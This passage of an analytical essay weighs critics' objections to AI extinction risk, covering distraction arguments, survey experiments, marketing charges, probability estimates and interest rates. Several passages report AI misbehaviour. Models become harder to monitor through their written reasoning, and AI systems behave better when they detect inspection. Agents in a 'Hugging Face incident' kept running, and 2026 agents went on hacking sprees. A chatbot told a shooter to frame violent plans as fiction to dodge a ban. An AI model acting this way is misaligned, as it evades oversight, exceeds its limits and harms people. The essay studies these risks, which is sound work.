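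The trend may be hard to reverse, because it comes partly from improvements that make models more useful. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make models better at controlling what they write. These abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

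AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, which makes it more important to detect when they don't. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, in which case another computer system would make the decision.

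## Doubts about priorities: present harms and human misuse

Some critics accept that AI may become hard to control but don't want preventing extinction to be the top priority, however likely extinction is. They argue that AI is already harming people, and that the companies and criminals who use it are a more urgent concern than machines with their own aims. In September 2026, they had to make this case amid public alarm about extinction, which one researcher's resignation had set off.

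### Jacob Coxon's warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

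Two Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried, as TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports.

All this is good evidence of what people at the two companies believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

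The forecast also grew more alarming as people repeated it. Coxon named the end of the decade but gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined the two into a chance of more than 10% by the next World Cup, in 2030.

### Marcus, Marx and Ball

Gary Marcus replied two days later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defended Coxon against people who had lied about his career or called him a political operative. He thought Coxon was well placed to describe how people at the two companies think, but saw little reason to believe that those people understand how the world works outside their technical field. Marcus argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it gets from there to killing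 every last person, and he had never seen anyone do this with any sophistication. This is a strong objection to Coxon's "kill us all" claim, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's argument, which ends in disempowerment and doesn't require everyone to die.

Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, is much more dismissive. *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (Marx, 2026) contrasts the imagined catastrophe with the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The shooter killed two relatives at home, then five students and a teacher at a school. OpenAI had already banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent scenarios, but its leaders decided not to tell the authorities. According to the reporting Marx cites, a second account stayed open, and the chatbot helped plan the attack over eight months. It also advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as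 fiction to avoid another ban. The province and many of the victims' families are suing OpenAI.

The science writer Philip Ball objected in Prospect to how the debate is framed. He thinks the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms, so reporters treat its employees as the experts on what AI will do to the world and label everyone else "sceptics". He thinks even arguing about whether the risk is 10% or 1% concedes too much.

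| Critic | On extinction | What the critic regards as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Doesn't believe machines will try to take over anytime soon | Deaths caused by reckless use of AI, vulnerable infrastructure, companies that regulate themselves, concentrated power |
| Marx | Says such scenarios will never happen | Chatbots that assist violence, environmental damage, the companies themselves |
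| Ball, in Prospect | Objects to the framing more than to the numbers | Job losses, stolen creative work, energy use, disinformation, the industry's power, possibly help with bioweapons |

None of them thinks AI is safe. On Fox Business in October, Marcus warned that AI would cost human lives and that the White House was leaving too much to the companies (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). In 2023 he described a scenario in which someone uses AI to manipulate markets, the victims blame Russia, and the dispute could end in nuclear war. Asked about extinction, he answered "I don't know", according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. These fears put him much closer to Coxon than the headlines suggested.

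Marx's position depends on how likely the scenarios are. If they will never come true, they shouldn't lead the agenda, but that is a claim about the risk, not about priorities. Ball comes closer to arguing purely about priorities. Even so, someone who accepted Hubinger's 10% could hardly rank extinction below stolen copyright. A critic who ranks it lower has to reject the figure, think that nothing useful can be done about the risk, or believe that work on present harms would also prevent the catastrophe.

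The journalist Josh Marshall shares much of this suspicion of the industry, but he cautioned against dismissing the warnings by reflex. He wrote in Talking Points Memo that many left-leaning critics had answered that the companies were trying to scare people. He thought this answer fitted too easily with what the critics already assumed.

### The distraction argument

The most common argument about priorities is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI causes now. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argued that the doomsday story encourages countries to race for AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The editors wanted "serious discussion about actual risks" instead, a phrase quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), but the two sides disagree about whether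 extinction is an actual risk. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI's social harms, has called the doomsday story a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI.

Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate public debate while they call for self-regulation.
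3. It lets AI companies direct public discussion toward future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so their reasoning deserves a careful check.)

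Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the fear. This seems right about the boom, but fear did help to create OpenAI. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), worry about the danger was part of the justification for founding the company in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind. The first effect is therefore real in at least one important case, but it doesn't follow that anyone stopped working on biased or dangerous products because of it.

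Executives were prominent in the debate before anyone asked them about extinction, mostly because of their money and position. In other industries, such as tobacco and energy, executives who wanted to avoid regulation played risks down. Warning that a product might kill everyone is an unlikely way to seek self-regulation, because it gives lawmakers a reason to step in. But AI companies also want lighter rules. A few weeks before Coxon resigned, Sam Altman and Elon Musk took part in a meeting in North Carolina where the American government urged other countries to take a "hands off" approach, according to TechCentral.ie.

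Little evidence supports the third effect. Companies often respond quickly to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. A company that wanted the public to worry about the future would have no reason to prevent those reports.

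In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples are evidence against the fourth effect, but extinction had far less political attention at that time than it did after the alarm of 2026.

The later evidence is mixed. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents in September 2026 probably took some time from other subjects, since senators have only so many days for hearings. But an observer quoted by Mowshowitz reports that all the senators who spoke favored much harsher liability for AI developers. Liability would also help the families at Tumbler Ridge. If the interest in rogue agents leads to such a law, it will have done more about present harms than a hearing on those harms that produced no result.

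Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data may be a priority for addressing present harms but do nothing to prevent a takeover. Calling one concern a distraction from another also assumes that the other matters more. If the risk of extinction were 10% in a decade, someone could complain just as fairly that copyright disputes were distracting people from it.

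### What the survey experiments found

Part of the distraction argument is that people who read about extinction become less worried about present harms. This is easy to test, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did so, with 10,800 participants in total.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the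 answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

The table gives the average change in rating among people who read about existential risk.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 (not significant) |
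| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Immediate harms would be serious | 1–10 | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi therefore used a stricter standard, and the labels in the table follow it.

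The headlines did make an AI catastrophe seem more possible, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones. The exception was the fall of 0.42, which the distraction argument predicts and which narrowly missed the stricter standard. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Calculations from the published figures show that this experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect on this rating is unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

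Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through weeks of coverage like that of September 2026. And a person can rate every harm 9 out of 10, so separate ratings don't show what people would give up if they had to choose.

Opinion polls from that September are consistent with the experiments. According to figures from the pollster David Shor in Mowshowitz's roundup, 80% of American voters thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause widespread job losses in the next five to ten years, and 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Together, these figures mean that at least 44% thought both.

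The distraction argument is mostly about institutions, however, and surveys of the public can't measure what institutions do. Voters can worry about two things at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors that assigns four of them to frontier models has only six left for hiring software and chatbots. A foundation with a fixed budget faces the same choice. To test whether this happens, researchers would have to compare budgets, staffing, hearings and laws before and after a surge of concern such as the one Coxon set off. They would also have to estimate what would have happened without the surge, because a new AI safety agency might bring in money that nobody would have spent on addressing AI bias anyway.

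### The argument from human frailty

Another argument for the same priorities is that people are responsible for the harm. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a columnist argues that the agents that went on hacking sprees in 2026 had not escaped human control, because their makers had encouraged the behavior and then stopped paying attention. The column relies on Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND, who studied with colleagues whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but found that each route would need human action and that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles.

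Gebru makes a similar point with a comparison quoted in a WirelessWire column by the Japanese writer yomoyomo (2026). When a bridge falls down, people ask who built such a weak bridge and whether anyone inspected it, not whether the bridge was conscious or why it decided to collapse.

Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human failings, including ignorance, carelessness, greed and malice, in individuals or in organizations. In outline, the argument is:

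1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. Reducing the relevant frailty would therefore reduce the risk.
3. We have good reasons to reduce it anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

The first premise is probably false if "frailty" has its usual meaning. Several research groups could each publish a sensible, careful result, and someone could combine the results into something dangerous that none of the groups had reason to expect. RAND's finding doesn't support the premise, because human action is different from human frailty. A laboratory technician who fills a routine order for an apparently legitimate customer has acted, but hasn't necessarily been careless, even if the customer turns out to be an AI.

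A defender can reply that these are human failings too, because the groups should have coordinated and the laboratory should have had better checks. But by that standard, every disaster involving technology counts as human frailty if we trace it back far enough, so the premise is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to work on. To be useful, the argument has to name the particular failings that matter, and finding them may require studying takeover scenarios, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

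The Hugging Face incident illustrates this. It involved many human failings, from weak isolation to monitors that nobody had switched on, and it strongly supports Gebru's case for inspections. But inspectors also need to know what to inspect. OpenAI's agents kept going partly because many of their tasks had never been solved and they got no reward for stopping, which people learned by studying the agents' behavior. Bridge inspectors likewise rely on engineers who study how bridges fail. Inspecting AI systems is harder in one respect, because they can behave better when they detect an inspection.

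Swoboda and colleagues add that some frailties may be impossible to fix. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, and if leading experts can be that wrong, it is hard to trust people to manage the danger. If a superintelligence did turn out to be dangerous, people might not get a second chance.

These objections don't rule out a more modest version of the argument. Liability, working monitors and the kinds of resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend may prevent more harm per dollar than research on AI takeovers, while also protecting people from criminals. This could well be true of the next billion dollars, but it depends on costs and effects that could change as spending grows, so it might not be true of the tenth billion.

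### Whether the warnings are marketing

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", because he knew that many people would call it one. The best version of the charge is that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product. Serazio (2026) argues this in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, reasoning that investors will assume a technology able to end civilization can also handle routine tasks such as email. Jacobin uses the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The article accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. It also explains why sincere people might keep building something they fear. If careless rivals would build it anyway, the danger gives a careful company a reason to build it first.

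The evidence about sincerity mostly favors the people who resigned. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Mills reports that he told Axios he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he still owned shares in OpenAI. At a Stanford event in November he called them "blood money" but said he would keep them because he liked money, and a few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organizations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

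He is also one of several; Robert O'Callahan, for example, resigned from Google because he didn't want to help speed up AI with better chips. Mowshowitz argues that if companies wanted to spread these warnings as advertising, they wouldn't discourage employees from talking about the subject, and the most worried employees wouldn't need to resign to speak. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in public than in private. This is good evidence against a coordinated campaign by the staff, but weaker evidence about executives, who can let others do the warning and still benefit from it.

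It is hard to tell whether they do benefit. Marcus believes that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer, with investors adding billions after every new alarm. After Coxon's posts, OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026, mainly because of safety concerns. Globes reports in *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) that analysts had expected the sale to raise at least $60 billion, but adds that OpenAI may already have planned the delay. Anthropic went ahead with its offering, with a prospectus that warned of existential risk. In November it raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest public offering ever. Before the sale, some estimates had been as high as $100 billion raised and a valuation of $2 trillion.

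One company postponed its offering and the other set a record, so the outcomes are weak evidence for either side. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because of the warnings, in spite of them, or because its models were selling well. The prospectus is also weak evidence that the warnings are either sincere or a sales tactic, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

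The warnings have been bad advertising to the general public. In a poll that Mowshowitz cites, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. The companies' commercials also avoid the subject. Serazio studied more than seventy of them and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The companies apparently don't expect warnings of extinction to attract customers, so if the warnings do help promote AI, they promote it to investors and perhaps to governments.

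Some skeptics also suspect that the companies want strict rules because small competitors couldn't afford to follow them. Soon after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company quickly agreed. Yomoyomo found this unnaturally smooth and suspected a cartel of American companies. The journalist Jeff Jarvis similarly fears regulation that would suit the biggest firms.

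This version of the charge is easier to check, because a sincere company should accept limits on its own products as well as on others'. Anthropic has asked for a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases. But according to TechCentral.ie, it also refused to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

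## Doubts about the evidence and the probability estimates

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone, so an estimate such as Hubinger's 10% is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Some skeptics doubt that reasoning without disputing any particular claim about AI. They think people multiply guesses together, treat the results as measurements, and forget how earlier predictions of doom turned out.

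### Long chains and separate pathways

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (*Scientific American*, 2017) that every AI doomsday scenario requires a long series of events and fails if any one of them doesn't happen. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five conditions: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand its own workings, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to shut it down. Winfield called the risk improbable, though not impossible.

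The table shows how quickly a chain of equally likely steps can shrink.

| Probability of each step | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 80% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

The arithmetic is right, but a long chain of conditions isn't always unlikely. Six steps at 90% each still give about a 53% chance overall. Winfield's five conditions would have to average about 40% each for the total to be 1%, and neither he nor Shermer estimated the probability of any of them. Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. For example, Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't depend on an AI that improves itself.

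Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this kind of multiplication "a doomed methodology". *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates the problem with a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to under 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he won the nomination.

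Silver had apparently judged the late stages as they looked in August. But a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he seemed, so his odds at the fifth should be higher. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. At the start, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying that across six stages gives 1.6%. The correct figure is 27%, because a strong candidate passes all six 53% of the time.

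The steps toward an AI catastrophe could also have a common cause. If giving AI systems the goals their makers intend turns out to be very hard, more systems will seek power, and safeguards that rely on other AI systems will be more likely to fail. Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, so he avoided the simplest form of the mistake, which is to treat the steps as independent. But people find it hard to imagine how much they would learn from watching several unlikely things happen, and those who can't imagine it tend to give middling probabilities.

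Splitting a step in two can test whether an estimate is low only because the argument has many steps. If someone gives a step 50%, two equally likely halves should get about 71% each, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. If the person still gives each half 50%, the overall estimate has fallen only because the list got longer.

Yudkowsky goes too far in advising people never to multiply probabilities. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and separate figures for each step let people see where they disagree. Silver's forecast is only one case, and the Arbital entry concedes that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015.

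Uncertainty about the probability of each step causes a different problem. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The overall risk is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chance. The average is 25%, but the risk is below 10% in three of the four cases. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead in this way. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% and thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But the average is still the relevant figure for someone who has to decide now, because nobody knows which of the four cases is real.

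Separate pathways raise the estimate. If three independent risks each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Yampolskiy writes that infinitely many pathways lead to a dangerous AI, but the number of pathways is a poor guide to their combined probability. If the most likely pathway has a 1% chance and each of the others is half as likely as the one before, their combined probability is no more than 2%. People can inflate an estimate by listing pathways as easily as they can shrink it by listing steps. For example, ten independent pathways, each casually assigned a 2% chance, give a combined probability of about 18%.

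A common cause makes a whole chain of events more likely, but it lowers the total risk from several pathways because the disasters tend to happen in the same futures. If the three 5% risks always occurred together, the total would be 5% instead of 14%.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection, that nobody has a sound method for producing these numbers. They set it out in July 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they still list in 2026 among the foundations of their view. The essay considers three kinds of estimate that might persuade a skeptic.

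An inductive estimate comes from counting similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. For example, an insurer can estimate one driver's risk of a crash from the records of other drivers in the same city. People have proposed several reference classes for extinction by AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but none of them shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

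A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the event would happen. Scientists have never observed a giant asteroid impact, but they can still estimate the risk of one. They can work out how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to calculate roughly how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this is shaky and doesn't help estimate whether people could control AGI.

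That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Their written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster.

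A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about a trillion forecasts using Brier scores, or about a hundred million using a logarithmic score. This setup exaggerates the difficulty, because the scores of people who answer different questions also differ by luck. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the same assumptions. That is still far more than anyone answers, and skill at predicting ordinary rare events might not carry over to extinction.

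The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone torn between 0.01% and 1% is safer answering close to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. For both reasons, they suspect the published figures are too high.

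Low estimates, such as one in a million, also lack a reference class or theory to support them. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction. But that figure would describe current AI, not the future systems that people fear.

Very low estimates are especially sensitive to the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Suppose a skeptic's argument implies a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, or 500 times the skeptic's figure. An estimate of 10% would hardly change if it had the same chance of being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom on this point, but only to argue that forecasts have to be guesses.

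Narayanan and Kapoor also find it hard to avoid using numbers themselves. Lina Khan, then the head of the Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They commented that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a cutoff of around 0.015% for the label. It is difficult to choose a cutoff without some idea of which estimates are reasonable, even though the cutoff isn't itself an estimate.

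Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, objected in a comment on the essay that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but it's hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and Englander would also require those policies to help if it were high.

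Another reader asked what forecasters assume about efforts to prevent the catastrophe when they estimate P(doom). For an asteroid, scientists can calculate the danger of doing nothing. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a useful product. A forecast of 1% is therefore a reason to relax only if it means that AI isn't very dangerous, and it could instead mean that AI is very dangerous but people will work hard to control it.

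### Failed predictions of doom

History might be a better guide than forecasts. In a 2017 article, Shermer mentions the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". In *Skeptic*, he lists 13 supposed existential threats, from nuclear war and overpopulation to nanotechnology, ISIS and Donald Trump.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) describes AI as the latest in a series of popular fears about the end of civilization. Few people had such fears during the Industrial Revolution, and later worries about running out of coal hardly reached the public. Popular fear that technology would destroy civilization began right after the First World War, when nearly every commentator worried about increasingly powerful weapons. Fears about nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming followed. The essay adds that people should evaluate the reasoning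 behind each prediction separately.

These predictions weren't all entirely wrong. Some writers between the wars expected air forces to bomb cities indiscriminately and destroy civilization. The bombing happened, but civilization survived. Warnings can also change what happens. Fear of another war helped produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, though neither prevented the Second World War. When people do avert a danger they were warned about, the warning looks false afterwards.

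Predictions of extinction have a further problem, because nobody survives a correct one to record it. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants face ten extinction threats in turn. If each threat has a 10% chance of killing everyone, about 350 planets survive all ten. If each has a 0.1% chance, about 990 survive. In both cases the survivors see ten failed predictions and no successful ones, so the success rate alone can't tell them how dangerous the threats were. (Philosophers disagree about whether the fact of having survived is itself evidence that the danger was low.)

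This objection doesn't apply to predictions of famine, collapse or mass death, because people could have lived to see those come true. If extinction threats were common and serious, we might also expect some disasters to have killed a tenth or half of humanity, but none has since industrialization. The record is therefore good evidence that popular fears of technology tend to be exaggerated.

Shermer's list of 13 threats doesn't justify a tiny probability, though. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. For 13 failures, that is 1 in 15, or about 7%, slightly higher than Carlsmith's original estimate. This isn't a serious estimate of the risk from AI, since several of those threats could still come true and AI differs from all of them. But the rule would give a probability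 as low as 0.1% only after about a thousand failures.

### What interest rates imply

Market prices reflect the beliefs of many people with money at stake, so they might be more informative than surveys. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People save in order to have more later. If they expect to be dead or very rich, they have less reason to save, and borrowers have to offer them more. The simplest version of the theory is

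*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. *ρ* measures impatience and includes the risk of extinction. If *σ* is 1 and *ρ* is 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, while an AI boom with growth of 30% a year would give 31%.

If there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, a lender has only a 90% chance of being around to enjoy the repayment. To make up for this, the repayment has to be about 1.11 times as large (1/0.9), or about one percentage point more interest per year.

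| Chance of extinction within ten years | Percentage points added to the real rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 7 |

The test can therefore detect only a large risk in the near future. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 would add about 0.005 percentage points.

The United States sells bonds called TIPS whose value rises with inflation, so their yield measures the real interest rate fairly directly. On November 19, 2026, ten-year TIPS sold at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at auction since July 2002, according to the German market report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). A year earlier the yield was 1.843%, as Enna (2025) reported in *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*. The rise of 1.06 percentage points happens to match what a new 10% risk of extinction would add.

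That is almost certainly a coincidence, because investors had more ordinary reasons to demand higher yields. Inflation was 3.8% in October, and markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates on December 9. In August, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo (2026) blamed high long-term rates on inflation and fiscal problems. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that borrowing to build data centers was probably contributing. The ten-year real yield also rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). If fear of extinction had caused that rise, investors would have had to raise their estimates of the risk over the next ten years by almost three percentage points in those ten days.

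Real rates are high but not unprecedented. The 30-year rate reached 3.05% in mid-July, compared with a peak of 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026). Investors clearly don't expect growth of 30% a year or a very high risk of extinction in the near future, but they could be allowing for a smaller risk. If impatience accounts for 1 percentage point, a rate of 2.9% fits either growth of 1.9% with no risk of extinction or growth of 0.9% with a 10% risk over ten years.

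Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. People who fear a depression rather than extinction will want more safe savings, which pushes interest rates down. In a fuller version of the formula, uncertainty about growth also lowers the rate. If *σ* is 1, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points in growth would cancel the effect of a 10% extinction risk. The financial news company Blockworks reports that the economist Caleb Maresca has written one paper in which AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them nearly to zero.

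In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner. If investors had only become more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen.

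In the simplest model, the falls mean that investors expected slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited plenty. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations that involve neither, such as AI enriching households that save a lot, and they can't tell which explanation is right. The study is therefore better evidence that bond investors take AI seriously than of what they expect it to do.

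Markets are also badly suited to bets on extinction, because nobody would survive to collect the winnings. An investor who thinks interest rates are too low can bet that they will rise, but profits only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the money. Chow and his co-authors acknowledge that if everyone were short-sighted, rates wouldn't respond to the danger.

Tyler Cowen thinks people's investments reveal what they believe. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) quotes the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy but sees some chance that it will kill everyone. Betting against the stock market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replies that Chivers could keep his ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out when prices crash. He argues that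 most catastrophes would have an alarming stage when Chivers could cash in. Since few people who worry about AI buy these options, Cowen suspects that deep down they don't expect it to turn out so badly.

This is a reasonable challenge to someone who expects a slow, visible disaster, but a much weaker one to someone who expects a sudden disaster or sees little use in a windfall shortly before it.

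Share prices are no easier to interpret, because growth raises them and extinction risk lowers them. In a simple model, a share is worth next year's payout divided by (required return + annual extinction risk − growth). With a required return of 8%, growth of 3% and no extinction risk, it is worth 20 times the payout. If growth rises to 8% and annual extinction risk to 5%, the value is the same. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, calculated in October 2026 that a pessimist's assumptions could justify the stock market's price of 20 times expected earnings. But he seemed to concede Cowen's point about interest rates, as he called the next part of the episode "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

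### What would change each side's mind

A prediction of extinction is hard to test because nobody would survive to confirm it, and the fact that it hasn't happened yet doesn't show that it won't. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) objects that speculation about AI is vague and full of unfounded assertions, and that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would emerge.

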